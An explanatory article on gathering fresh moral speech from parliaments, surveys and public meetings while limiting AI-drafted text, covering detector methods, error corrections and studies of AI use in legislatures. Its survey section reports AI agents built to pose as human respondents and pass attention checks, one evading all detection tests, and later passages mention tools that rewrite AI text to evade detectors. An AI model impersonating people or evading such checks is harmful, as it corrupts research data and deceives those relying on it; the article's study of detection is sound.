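# Collecting moral speech with little AI drafting: parliaments, courts, assemblies, interviews and focus groups since 2022

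## Fresh moral data and the ways AI text can reach it

Moral expression is speech or writing in which a person judges, justifies or questions what is right, wrong, fair, owed or blameworthy. For example, a woman might tell a town meeting, "You can't promise people a bed for the winter and then lock the door in January, that's just wrong." She is making a moral judgement and giving a broken promise as her reason. Social scientists and philosophers collect such material to learn what people think is right and how they argue for it.

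Fresh moral data are records of moral expression from after November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT to the public. Older archives cannot replace them, because values change and new questions arise. A collection from 2015 is evidence about the values people held then. Hardly anyone before 2022 had an opinion on whether it is acceptable to let a chatbot answer a survey that pays for your own views.

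AI research also needs moral data from people, because developers train language models (the programs behind chatbots) on human writing, and researchers compare the models' moral verdicts with human ones. A popular source is r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they were to blame. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) recounts how researchers have used its posts and verdicts to study social norms and the assignment of blame, and to evaluate language models on morality. The date of a post matters when evaluating a model, which may have seen an old dilemma and the forum's verdict on it during training. To reduce the overlap with known training data, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 2,939 dilemmas from the first three months of 2025. They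 asked four models who was at fault, then altered the stories and asked again. Trivial edits flipped 7.5% of the verdicts, while retelling the same conflict from another point of view flipped 24.3%.

A recent post is less likely to be in the training data, but its writer could have asked ChatGPT to compose it.

### Online writing as a doubtful source

AI drafting means using a language model to write or substantially rewrite words that a person then delivers as their own. Readers of a web page see only the finished text, which now often comes from a model. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and estimated that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text by August 2026. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from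 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. It was lowest, at 11.6%, on the few hundred most heavily linked domains and highest, at 27.5%, on the least connected ones, where personal sites and local organisations are found. This makes it harder to find ordinary people's own words on those sites.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found a lower share in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, with 10% of English-language pages in July 2026 showing significant signs of AI authorship. They counted the pages flagged by one detector, a program that classifies text as human-written or AI-generated. Visokay and colleagues corrected for detector error and weighted their sample to match the whole archive. These differences in method probably account for much of the gap. The restriction to English does not explain it, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than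 in other languages.

For collecting fresh data, the more relevant figure from Bestvater and colleagues is that over a third of pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI authorship. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry such a date, and the Pew Research Center, which published the analysis, warns that these pages are not a random subset of the web.

Forums where people argue may be less affected by AI text, or were until recently. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) examined 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024 and found little machine-generated text overall, though it peaked at up to 9% in some communities in some months. Discussion forums had the least, and the share in r/politics never rose above 1.28%. The paper's explanation is that people go to such places to give their own views. Its estimate is deliberately low, because it counts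 only texts of at least 250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) that the detector flagged with very high confidence, and its data stop in December 2024. It would be wrong to call all online moral argument machine-written, but detectors are too limited for a researcher to tell dependably whether AI wrote a particular post from 2026.

### AI answers in surveys and crowd work

Asking people directly through an online survey used to be the obvious way around this. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, put that in doubt by building an AI agent that filled in surveys as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, the questions survey firms use to catch careless respondents and simple bots. Westwood showed that such an agent was possible, but not how many were answering real surveys.

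In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for AI agents answering online surveys. They put 12 detection tests into one survey and gave it first to 211 people in person, to be sure they were human, and to a range of AI agents. Five tests separated the two groups well. The best one measured typing and flagged answers that arrived too fast, too evenly or with too few keystrokes. Others used questions that an AI system answers easily and most people cannot, or instructions in transparent text that software can read but people can't see. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests, while every commercial agent working from a simple prompt failed.

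The team then ran the survey on seven online platforms, with between 76 and 205 respondents on each. Failure rates ranged from 6.0% on Prolific, which was not statistically different from the in-person group's rate, to 41.0% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small paid tasks. The tests never caught a final agent, whose designer knew all of them, but it took 22.5 minutes to complete a survey that people finished in about eight, and it cost $6.23 to run for a $1 reward.

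The survey's last question was a moral one: how ethical is it to use AI to complete online surveys? The average rating was 2.47 among responses that failed the tests and 1.04 among those that passed. Mechanical Turk respondents overall therefore looked far more lenient than the people surveyed in person (2.33 against 0.86). When the team dropped the flagged responses, about three quarters of that gap disappeared, and the rest was not statistically significant. This is direct evidence that AI answers can distort a measured moral opinion. But some of the flagged respondents may have been real people who pasted in text from elsewhere and presumably think that acceptable, so excluding them could remove sincere views along with fake ones.

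Researchers dispute how bad the problem is. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that the alarm fails to distinguish between people who get help with an answer, agents that complete a survey when given a link, and agents that operate undetected inside a managed panel. They argue that only the last would threaten the whole field, and that nobody has shown it happening. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. A Prolific-funded study, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood replied that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and does not share its detection tool. Zhang and colleagues, who work at universities and have published their data, also report that some platforms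 appear clean but Mechanical Turk does not.

For moral expression, the worst case is probably a real person who asks a chatbot to help with a free-text answer. Zhang and colleagues concede that their tests may miss this. In a study that *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites, 34% of participants on a major crowdsourcing platform said they had used language models for open-ended questions, and the AI-generated answers were more alike than the human ones. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, logged copying and pasting on a page with one open-ended question and found that 45% of participants did one or the other. Copying does not prove that they used a chatbot, but many of the answers read like a chatbot's. They also report an experiment in which up to 24% of crowd workers used a model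 after being asked not to. The remedy they rate highest for verification is a supervised live session in which participants answer aloud, which is also the most laborious of those they list.

### Models that learn from model output

Machine-written text also worries the people who build the models, because text on the web today will be used to train later models. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues showed that when each generation of a model learns indiscriminately from the output of earlier ones, rare events in the original data vanish and the model's behaviour narrows. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises this result, which is known as model collapse. In the simplest case, a researcher fits a bell curve to some data, draws new data from the fitted curve and fits again, and after enough rounds the spread shrinks to nothing. Later work, *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026),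 reports that replacing the real data at each round can have very different results from adding synthetic data to it. Researchers disagree about whether adding is enough to prevent collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports a proof, for one simple kind of model, that accumulation keeps the error from growing without limit, alongside arguments that it only delays the collapse and that each round may need fresh real data. Some of the disagreement is verbal, since, as *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) notes, definitions of collapse vary. These are general results about statistical models, so applying them to moral text is an inference, but a natural one, because the rare events in a collection of moral judgements are the minority verdicts and unusual reasons that a collector would want to keep.

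### Four routes into a spoken record

Speech avoids some of this, because a person who stands up in a room cannot hand the whole appearance over to a software agent. But there are still four ways AI can reach the record of what was said. To illustrate them, we can call the woman from the town meeting Denise Walcott and suppose that the council wants to close a night shelter halfway through the winter.

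**A text drafted beforehand.** On Sunday Walcott asks a chatbot for a three-minute statement against the closure, and on Tuesday she reads it out. The line about the promise may be the chatbot's. This is the clearest case of AI drafting, but nobody in the hall will notice, because people often read from paper at public meetings. If she had written the statement herself and used the chatbot only to fix the spelling, it would not count as AI drafting. Whether the cases in between count depends on how "substantially" is interpreted.

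**Help received while speaking.** A councillor asks Walcott a question her statement does not cover, whether the neighbours, who have slept badly for two winters, deserve no say. Her phone, on the lectern, picks up the question and displays an answer, which she reads aloud. This is also AI drafting, only faster. Rilla and colleagues describe the online equivalent, in which participants let a screen-reading assistant guide them through a study. Unexpected questions are a good defence against statements drafted with AI in advance, but they don't prevent speakers from getting AI help on the spot.

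**Wording or views absorbed earlier.** In this case, Walcott speaks without a phone or notes, choosing her words as she goes. But she has spent several evenings discussing the shelter with a chatbot, and both the phrase and the principle behind it came from those conversations. This is AI influence, a change in a person's own wording or views caused by earlier contact with AI output, with no AI drafting of the words spoken.

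Such changes can last. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people judge 20 moral dilemmas alone and then, a week later, discuss the same dilemmas with one of two chatbots, one programmed to argue from rules and the other from consequences. The groups started level, but straight after the conversations they differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their leaning towards rules and by 0.98 in their leaning towards consequences, each in the direction of its own chatbot. When they judged alone again two weeks later, they still differed by 0.53 and 0.73. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), roughly a third of participants reversed their judgement on a classic dilemma after reading a model's counterarguments. Both experiments used AI text that pushed in a set direction, so they show that AI text can change moral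 views but are much weaker evidence of how everyday chatbots affect their users. Evidence that spoken vocabulary has shifted since ChatGPT's release also suggests that AI text can influence people.

**Alteration of the recording or transcript.** Finally, suppose that Walcott has never used a chatbot or absorbed anything from one, but the council runs its audio through software that transcribes the meeting and tidies the result. In the minutes, her accusation becomes "Ms Walcott raised concerns about the timing of the closure." A researcher who works from the minutes is then reading a model's words. Ordinary transcription software also makes errors, though they usually read less smoothly.

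Each route needs a different safeguard. Keeping the original audio exposes doctored minutes but doesn't help with the other three routes. Banning notes and phones stops people from reading out AI-drafted statements or being prompted live, but it doesn't affect what they took from a chatbot at home. Insulation is the degree to which a setting keeps AI drafting out of what is said and recorded there. A well-insulated setting can still be full of people whose opinions were partly shaped by a chatbot, as other people's are by a newspaper. Whether that is a problem depends on what the data is for. Someone who wants to know what residents think in 2026 should probably count Walcott's view as hers, wherever she got it, but the chatbot's influence is a real defect for someone who wants training text untouched by earlier models.

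### Whose words, and whose views

In any collection of speech, it is easy to confuse whether the words are the speakers' own with whether the speakers resemble the population of interest, the group the researcher wants to draw a conclusion about. These are independent questions and have to be checked separately.

Walcott's meeting might do very well on the first, because if paper and phones are banned and the audio is kept, everything on the tape is in somebody's own words. But only people who heard about the meeting, had the evening free and cared enough to come will be there, and the shelter's residents may not be among them. An online survey can have the opposite problem if it carefully selects a national sample but a chatbot writes a third of the free-text answers. Andrew Gordon, the Prolific researcher who led the study of 13 companies, told Retraction Watch that a retreat to in-person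 interviews would be "extremely regressive", because their samples are typically less diverse than online ones. He has an interest in saying so, but it is still a fair objection to the view that collecting real human speech is enough.

The answer to the first question can also be a matter of degree. Rilla and colleagues note that some participants use a model innocently, to translate instructions or make their writing more fluent. If Walcott's neighbour speaks little English and has a chatbot turn his own argument into a statement, the judgement is still his, but the wording is the chatbot's. A count of speakers who opposed the closure can include him. A study of how people put moral reasons into words cannot use his statement, though it could use what he originally said in his own language, if anyone recorded it.

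## Testing a transcript for AI-drafted text

A researcher who inherits a transcript usually cannot find out how the speakers prepared. If the collection is large enough, software can still give a rough estimate of how much of it is AI-drafted. The procedure has five steps:

1. Gather transcripts of the same setting from before November 2022, matching the new ones as closely as possible in language, length, kind of speech and method of transcription.
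2. Run a detector on the old transcripts. Hardly any of those speakers could have used a language model, so nearly every flag is a mistake. The flagging rate on this older material is the baseline, and it estimates the false positive rate, the share of human-written texts that the detector wrongly flags as AI-generated.
3. Run the same detector, with the same settings, on the new transcripts.
4. Correct the new flagging rate for false positives and for missed AI text. This takes a figure for the detector's sensitivity, the share of AI-drafted texts that it correctly flags.
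5. Decide what to discard.

Small changes in a detector's settings can spoil a comparison between old and new transcripts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) used essays submitted before ChatGPT's release as its baseline. Two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, wrongly flagged very few of them when only a plain "AI" verdict counted. Both can also return a "mixed" verdict, and when the researchers counted GPTZero's mixed verdicts and accepted less confident ones, its false positive rate rose about tenfold. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, points out that makers can also update a detector without notice. It is safest to run both batches of transcripts through the same version within a day or two.

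Researchers can't measure a detector's sensitivity on old transcripts, which contain no AI text. They have to rely on published tests or run the detector on AI drafts they generate themselves.

### Trained detectors and marker words

GPTZero and Pangram are detectors trained on large numbers of human and AI texts. They score each text and flag it if the score passes a threshold. A cheaper method is to count marker words, the words or punctuation marks that language models use more than people do, and see whether they become more common across the collection.

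Czuma (2026), in *the em—dash em—beds in Congress*, applied the counting method to 146,239 press releases from members of the US Congress, using as the marker a long dash between two words without spaces. Language models use this dash freely, but ordinary keyboards have no key for it and American press style puts spaces around a dash. The releases contained between 0.10 and 0.12 of these dashes per 1,000 characters in every year from 2021 to 2024, then 0.217 in 2025. Hyphens stayed as common as before, so software was probably not just converting them into dashes. The rate also nearly doubled among the 224 offices that published in all five years, so newcomers alone did not cause the rise. Czuma also tested three false release dates for ChatGPT, all before the real one, and found no increase after any of them.

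The result is still less secure than those checks suggest. Czuma had registered the analysis in advance, with a rule that no more than 2% of releases could have a leftover dash from the standard header, and about 5% did. Czuma therefore calls the interpretation exploratory, though later checks suggest that the leftover dashes did not cause the trend. The plan also required a 1.5-fold rise after ChatGPT's release. The rise was 1.55-fold with all the text pooled, but 1.43-fold with a simple average of the years. A new Congress and a new administration also arrived in January 2025, at the same time as the increase in dashes. The increase was similar in both parties, which counts against a purely political explanation, though new staff may have brought new habits to both.

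Counting dashes is useless for speech because whoever typed the transcript chose the punctuation. Transcription does preserve words, so marker words can be counted instead. In the same press releases, the odds that a release contained "underscore" roughly doubled after ChatGPT came out, and that rise began in 2023 or 2024, before the sharp increase in dashes. But a count of marker words can't distinguish AI drafting from AI's influence on how people speak, which may explain the rise and fall of "delve" in speech.

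Counting marker words also misses drafts from models that favor other words, and drafts whose users have deleted the markers. The researcher can't estimate the share of AI-drafted texts from the counts without knowing how often AI drafts in that genre use the markers. But anyone can check the counts, and the method works on remarks too short for a detector because the researcher pools them. A trained detector weighs many features at once, so deleting one word makes little difference. It also classifies each text, so the researcher can estimate the share that is AI-drafted and correct for the detector's errors. But a detector can fail badly on material unlike its training texts, and users of commercial detectors can't see why a text was flagged.

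### A classifier for parliamentary texts

For *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026), Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues trained a detector that anyone can inspect. They started with 1,400 texts from the UK Parliament and 1,400 from Sweden's, all written before chatbots. Google's Gemini summarised each text, and then a model wrote a new text from the summary alone, as a politician with a few key points might ask a chatbot to do. Gemini wrote all the new Swedish texts and half of the UK ones, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote the rest. The team removed the punctuation, split everything into paragraphs and kept those of at least 30 words.

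The program then gives each word and each pair of neighbouring words a weight. The starting weight is its count in the AI texts minus its count in the human texts, divided by the sum of the two. A word that occurs 30 times in the AI texts and 10 times in the human texts starts at (30 − 10) / 40, or +0.5. Training then adjusts the weights repeatedly to reduce the number of errors. To classify a passage, the program adds up the weights of all its words and word pairs, plus a constant. It labels the passage AI if the total is zero or more, and human if the total is negative. "United Kingdom" raises the total because the models tended to use it, while "UK" lowers it.

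The program correctly classified 95.0% of the UK paragraphs and 97.2% of the Swedish paragraphs that the team had held back from training. The false positive rates were 6.2% and 4.3%, and the risk of at least one false positive grows with the length of a document. If a human-written statement has ten paragraphs and each independently has a 6.2% chance of being wrongly flagged, the chance that at least one is flagged is 1 − 0.938¹⁰, or about 47%. So Suvanto and colleagues added a confidence threshold. They counted a paragraph only if its total was at least 5.0 away from zero for the UK, or 7.0 for Sweden. At those levels, the program had correctly classified at least 98% of a separate set of paragraphs.

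In one of their examples, a model-written sentence about peace and stability scored 13.6. Changing "United Kingdom" to "UK" lowered the score to 8.8, and a handful of other synonyms lowered it to 2.94. Suvanto and colleagues point out that the sentence was still classified as AI text, but a paragraph with that score would not have counted in their survey because it falls below the 5.0 threshold.

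They then ran the program on 4,209 UK texts and 13,565 Swedish ones from 2021 to April 2026, first on each whole text and then on each paragraph.

| UK year | Whole text flagged | At least one paragraph flagged | Swedish session | Whole text flagged | At least one paragraph flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.13% | 2.35% | | | |
| 2022 | 0.13% | 3.51% | 2021–22 | 0.03% | 0.99% |
| 2023 | 0.13% | 4.44% | 2022–23 | 0.11% | 1.66% |
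| 2024 | 0.29% | 6.09% | 2023–24 | 1.85% | 4.06% |
| 2025 | 0.23% | 8.09% | 2024–25 | 4.73% | 7.99% |
| 2026 (to April) | 2.12% | 15.45% | 2025–26 (to April) | 6.47% | 9.43% |

*MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions*, Chalmers University of Technology's press release on the study, reports that the program was wrong only once on texts from 2021. That is true for each country when the program classifies whole texts. The headline figure, that almost one Swedish motion in ten contains AI-assisted text, comes from the paragraph method, which makes more mistakes. None of the texts in either country disclosed AI use.

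It is also unclear whether the UK documents are written statements, as the paper's data section says, or motions, as its results and discussion say. At Westminster, a written statement is normally a minister's announcement, which officials help to draft, while a motion is a proposal put before the House. The column headings and sample passages fit written statements. If the documents are written statements, the UK figures are mostly about government departments, and comparing them with motions from Swedish members means little.

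All of this concerns written documents, which is the main limitation for anyone collecting speech. Suvanto and colleagues deliberately avoided transcribed speeches. Transcripts keep traces of spontaneous talk even after editors have tidied them, and models are difficult to prompt into imitating those traces. A program trained on real transcripts and AI imitations might therefore learn to tell talk from prose, and would then classify an AI-drafted speech as human because the speaker had added a few asides. The 95% accuracy can't be assumed to hold for a debate or a hearing.

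### From the flagging rate to the true share

A detector flags most of the AI-drafted texts and a few of the others, and the flagging rate is the sum of the two. Working backwards from that sum gives:

true share = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

The share of UK texts with at least one flagged paragraph was 2.35% in 2021, which serves as the false positive rate, and 15.45% in 2026. The sensitivity has to be assumed, because nobody knows which of the real statements were AI-drafted. If it is 0.9, the true share is 0.131 / 0.8765, or about 15%. If it is 0.6, the true share is 0.131 / 0.5765, or about 23%. The first answer is close to the raw rate only because the false flags and the misses nearly cancel out.

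Sensitivity matters even more when the researcher discards the flagged statements. If the program flags about 155 of 1,000 statements from 2026 and has a sensitivity of 0.9, the flagged statements include about 134 AI-drafted ones and 20 human ones. Discarding them leaves 845 statements, of which 15, or 1.8%, are AI-drafted. If the sensitivity is 0.6, discarding the same number leaves 91 AI-drafted statements among the 845, or almost 11%. The researcher can't tell from the flags which of these is the case.

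Discarding flagged texts also removes some that people drafted themselves, and these are more likely to come from speakers with a formal or formulaic style. It is often better to discard by kind of speech. In a hearing, for instance, a researcher could drop speech read or recited from a prepared text and keep unscripted speech. If neither option is acceptable, the researcher can at least run the analysis with and without the flagged texts to see whether they change the result.

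The formula assumes that the false positive rate stays the same over time, which the UK figures make doubtful. The paragraph rate had already risen to 3.51% in 2022, although ChatGPT came out only on 30 November of that year. Chance may account for some of the rise, which was from roughly 18 flagged statements in one year to 27 in the next. But new subjects and new ministers also change the vocabulary, and the weights come from texts written up to 2020. If the baseline had kept rising at the same pace, it would have reached 4.7% in 2023, 5.8% in 2024 and 7.0% in 2025, which is not far from what the program flagged. On that assumption, most of the UK increase before 2026 would come from the rising baseline, and the true share in 2026, at a sensitivity of 0.9, would be about 9%. Two points are a weak basis for a forecast, but the whole-text figures also show little change in the UK until 2026.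 The Swedish whole-text figures climb steadily from 2023, so the case for a real increase is stronger there.

One defence against false positives is a stricter threshold. When Suvanto and colleagues raised theirs to about 8 for the UK, false positives on the 2021 texts fell almost to zero, and the program could still classify around 90% of the texts. Using several baseline years also helps, because a single year cannot reveal drift. In their survey of the web, Visokay and colleagues let the detectors' error rates vary by language, text length and type of site, and change after the baseline period. They gave their final estimate as a range that reflected the uncertainty about those rates. A collector with a few hundred transcripts can't fit such a model, but can calculate the AI-drafted share using several plausible error rates and report all the results.

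In some languages, detector results cannot be corrected. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested free public detectors on Kazakh, and one flagged 81.4% of the human passages. The researchers then reset the thresholds to allow 1% false positives on a tuning set of Kazakh text. After that, no detector flagged more than 1.3% of the machine passages, and four flagged 1.6% to 2.5% of new human passages. A detector that flags human text more often than machine text makes the denominator of the correction formula negative, so the corrected estimate is meaningless.

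### How detectors perform in independent tests

The best commercial detectors are now very good on long texts that a model wrote from a simple request. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages, from novels to restaurant reviews, and on matching passages by four AI models. At the middle threshold, Pangram flagged none of the human passages as AI and GPTZero flagged 0.7%. Neither missed more than 3% of any model's output. RoBERTa, an older free detector, flagged 95% of the human passages. In Epoch AI's June 2026 test of 500-word passages, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages and Originality.ai flagged 4%. All three caught nearly all of the AI text written from a basic prompt.

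**Short texts.** People often speak for only a sentence or two before someone else does. On passages of under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found that false positive rates rose to as much as 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero, depending on the genre. GPTZero also missed far more AI text than it did on longer passages, and Originality.ai rejected some passages as too short. Joining everything one person said gives the detector a longer text, but it mixes an opening statement that may be AI-drafted with replies that almost certainly aren't.

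**Edited text.** Detectors do worst on mixtures of human and AI writing. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) used a small model to make extremely minor edits to human texts. ZeroGPT then flagged 32% of them, Pangram 43% and GPTZero 65%. If AI drafting means at least a substantial rewrite, these are false positives. The baseline won't reveal them, because people weren't yet using chatbots to edit speeches in 2021.

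In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite research abstracts to improve the prose, which is closer to AI drafting. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten abstracts from 2013–2015 and 80% of those from 2023–2025. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively. Given these figures, an assumed sensitivity of 0.6 is not especially pessimistic.

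People can also disguise AI text with commercial tools that rewrite it to evade detection. After Karr and colleagues ran their AI versions through one of these tools, the two detectors flagged fewer than 4% of them. Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram largely unaffected by a different tool, so the result depends on the products and versions used. Few people speaking at a public meeting would use such a tool. It is more likely that a speechwriter would show a chatbot some old speeches and ask for a new one in the same style. When Epoch AI did this with five passages by each author, the detectors missed between 10% and 18% of the imitations.

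Karr and colleagues also ran the detectors on unaltered abstracts. Neither detector flagged any from 2013–2015. For 2023–2025, Pangram flagged 2.1% of the chemistry abstracts, 24.1% of the political science ones and 26.6% of the theology ones. Theologians may use AI more than chemists do, but scores also rose with long words and academic vocabulary. Moral argument is more like theology than chemistry, so a baseline from an unrelated kind of text could badly mislead someone collecting moral speech.

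**Second-language speakers and other groups.** The best-known evidence of bias is a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues, recounted in Schnell's *Who Wrote This?* (2026). Seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. Rewording by AI made the essays look more human to the detectors, and the average fell to 11.6%. Those detectors are now out of date, but in 2026 researchers at Pindrop, a company that sells voice-fraud protection, tested 16 systems and found that most still flagged English learners' essays more often than native speakers', though the difference was usually small.

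*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian texts, suggests that part of the difference may come from the regimented conditions in which such groups often write, rather than from the writers themselves. If so, native speakers who have to follow a set form, as many do in court or in parliament, may be wrongly flagged too. Detectors can also miss AI text more often for some groups. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) compared four open-source detectors on over 200,000 texts, sorted by characteristics such as dialect, age and formality, and found low sensitivity for texts from underrepresented groups. A single correction for the whole collection would then give the wrong share of AI-drafted text for some groups.

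There is little evidence on how well detectors work on transcripts of speech. Suvanto and colleagues know of only one other study on detecting AI-generated parliamentary text. It used political speeches of known origin, but the AI ones came from a benchmark of model-generated speeches and were never delivered aloud. Researchers have also run detectors on real legislative speeches, but they cannot measure accuracy without knowing which speeches were AI-drafted. *Lost in Speech* (2026) gives indirect evidence from a different task, spotting false content in articles. Its text classifiers mostly did worse on automatic transcripts of the articles read aloud than on the originals, although in a few cases they did as well or better. Any sensitivity figure for transcripts will be a guess until someone tests detectors on transcripts of both AI-drafted and self-written speeches read aloud.

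### Why one flagged speaker proves little

A researcher who only wants to estimate the share of AI-drafted texts doesn't need to know which flags are wrong. Among 1,000 human-written statements, a false positive rate of 2.35% produces about 23 false flags, give or take a few, and the formula subtracts them without identifying them. This works only if the error rates are roughly right and the sample is large enough. With 100 statements, the expected number is two or three, but the actual number could easily be zero or five.

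Detector errors don't average out when judging a single speaker's statement. If the town council where Denise Walcott spoke about the night shelter has 1,000 statements on file, 20 of them drafted with AI, a detector that performs as in the more favourable UK case would flag 18 of the 20, along with 23 of the 980 that people wrote themselves. If Walcott's statement is among those 41, it is slightly more likely than not that she wrote it herself. In a setting where a third of the statements were AI-drafted, a flag from the same detector would be right 95% of the time. The reliability of a flag therefore depends on how common AI drafting is in that setting, so the corpus-wide estimate is needed to interpret it.

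A second detector provides only limited confirmation. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 articles, and they disagreed on 118. Pangram labelled 500 of the articles AI, and GPTZero classed 108 of those as human. Repeated flags on the same person aren't independent evidence either, because whatever in her style triggered the first will probably trigger the next. A politician's speeches from before 2022 can serve as a baseline, but most people who speak at a council meeting have no archive of earlier speeches.

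Human readers vary as much in how well they recognise AI text. Suvanto and colleagues cite studies in which people did little better than chance. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites one in which five daily users of language models made a single error on 300 articles. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts and revision histories and asking the writer to explain the work. In Walcott's case, that means asking to see her notes and asking her to explain her reasons.

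## Parliamentary debates

Members of a parliament argue in public about who deserves help, who should pay and who is to blame, and an official report prints what they say under their names. Most legislatures publish these reports for free. The archives go back decades, so collectors can use speech from before ChatGPT as a baseline. But members read many of their speeches from scripts, and chatbots now help write some of the scripts.

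### Spoken, read aloud and never spoken

In December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release, the Conservative MP Luke Evans gave what PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI* describes as the first speech in the UK Parliament written by AI. The Labour MP Kevin Brennan interrupted him and later joked that the interruption came from "KI, or Kevin intelligence" (Parallel Parliament, *Christmas Adjournment Debate*, 2022). Hansard, the official report of debates in the UK and several other Commonwealth parliaments, prints both men's words in the same format. A collector who wants people's own wording would keep Brennan's words and drop Evans's, and would have to make the same choice throughout the record.

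The main kinds of material are listed below, from least to most exposed to AI drafting. The order is a judgement based on how members usually prepare what they say.

| Material | Where the wording comes from | Insulation |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions (short interruptions that the speaker permits), points of order, and replies to them | The member, on the spot, reacting to something just said | High |
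| Answers to follow-up questions | The member, on the spot, often with a briefing to hand | Fairly high |
| Speeches from notes | Partly the notes, partly the moment | Moderate, and hard to judge from a transcript |
| Speeches read from a full text, ministerial statements, tributes | A text from beforehand, often by staff | Low |
| Written questions, written statements, motions, extensions of remarks | A document that nobody need have spoken | None |

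Even the speech in the first row may not be entirely free of AI drafting. A party manager may have given a member the question, and members can consult AI on their phones. CityNews' *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (2026) reports several members' accounts of their AI use. The Canadian Conservative Scott Reid said he had consulted an AI tool during question period, while a Liberal member heckled him, to find out which rule of the House the heckling broke. He could also have asked it for a reply to the heckler.

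The documents in the bottom row were never spoken, but they can look exactly like speech. The worst case is Extensions of Remarks, a section of the Congressional Record, the official report of the US Congress. It holds statements that members submit for the record, "even if they were not spoken live on the floor" (congress.wiki, 2026). Members could once correct the record at will, and it came to include whole speeches that nobody had delivered. According to Decker, in *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Congress made the appendix the formal place for such material in 1968, and members now fill it with congratulations, commendations, editorials and commentary. An extension often opens with the member "rising" to honour somebody, so software that collects everything under a member's name will mistake it for speech.

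There are enough extensions of remarks to affect a collection. The Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026) lists 756 pages of them from January to July 2026, compared with 9,609 pages of proceedings in the two chambers.

News reports also describe written texts as speeches. LBC's *Are politicians allowed to use AI?* reported that 243 of 4,200 Westminster "speeches" contained AI-assisted content, but the figure comes from Suvanto and colleagues, who deliberately used written texts.

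### How much of the US record is AI-drafted

Gillham (2026), in *Likely AI Language Surged Across the Congressional Record*, ran Originality.ai, the detector his company sells, on every English speaking turn of more than 100 words on the floor of either chamber. (A speaking turn is one person's continuous contribution before another person speaks.) These are the turns that it classified as likely AI:

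| | 2025 | 2026, to 17 August |
|---|---|---|
| House | 961 of 8,415 (11.4%) | 814 of 5,503 (14.8%) |
| Senate | 155 of 4,923 (3.1%) | 169 of 2,547 (6.6%) |
| Both | 1,116 of 13,338 (8.4%) | 983 of 8,050 (12.2%) |

The House supplied a larger share of the turns in 2026 than in 2025, which alone would raise the combined rate. With the 2025 mix of chambers, the 2026 rate would have been 11.8%, so the change in mix does not account for most of the rise.

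Nicholas Decker ran the Congressional Record since January 2023 through Pangram and found a much lower figure for speech. About 3% of floor speeches were largely AI-written, compared with 26% of extensions of remarks. He published this in a blog post that he calls a first pass at a paper, and has since withdrawn its claim that staff carry their AI habits from office to office. Pangram provided much of the detection for free.

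Several differences between the two analyses could explain the gap. In some tests, Originality.ai wrongly flags human text as AI more often than Pangram does. Gillham counted a whole turn as AI if the detector's score reached 0.50, while Decker's 3% covers only speeches that were largely AI. The apparent total almost doubled when Decker added partial AI use. Decker's material also starts in 2023, when few offices had taken up chatbots, so its average will be lower than one for 2026. Finally, Gillham left out turns of 100 words or fewer, while Decker describes running the entire Record. Short turns are mostly procedure and quick replies that nobody would draft with a chatbot, so including them lowers the share.

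The period and the short turns are probably bigger reasons than the choice of detector. The Economist's *AI-written speeches are taking over politics* also used Pangram, on turns of more than 100 words. The detector flagged far more than 3% in the Australian and Canadian parliaments, and the US House was not far behind them.

Neither Gillham nor Decker reports a flagging rate for Congress before ChatGPT. An earlier version of Gillham's study covered 2020 to 2026 and could have included one, but its September 2026 replacement starts in January 2025. Without this baseline, nobody can say what share of floor turns AI drafted. If Originality.ai's false positive rate on floor turns were 4%, as in Epoch AI's test, and its sensitivity were 0.9, the true shares would be about 5% in 2025 and 9.5% in 2026. But it flagged only 3.1% of Senate turns in 2025, so its false positive rate there must be below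 4%. So the rate from Epoch AI's test, which used another kind of text, can't be assumed to hold for floor turns.

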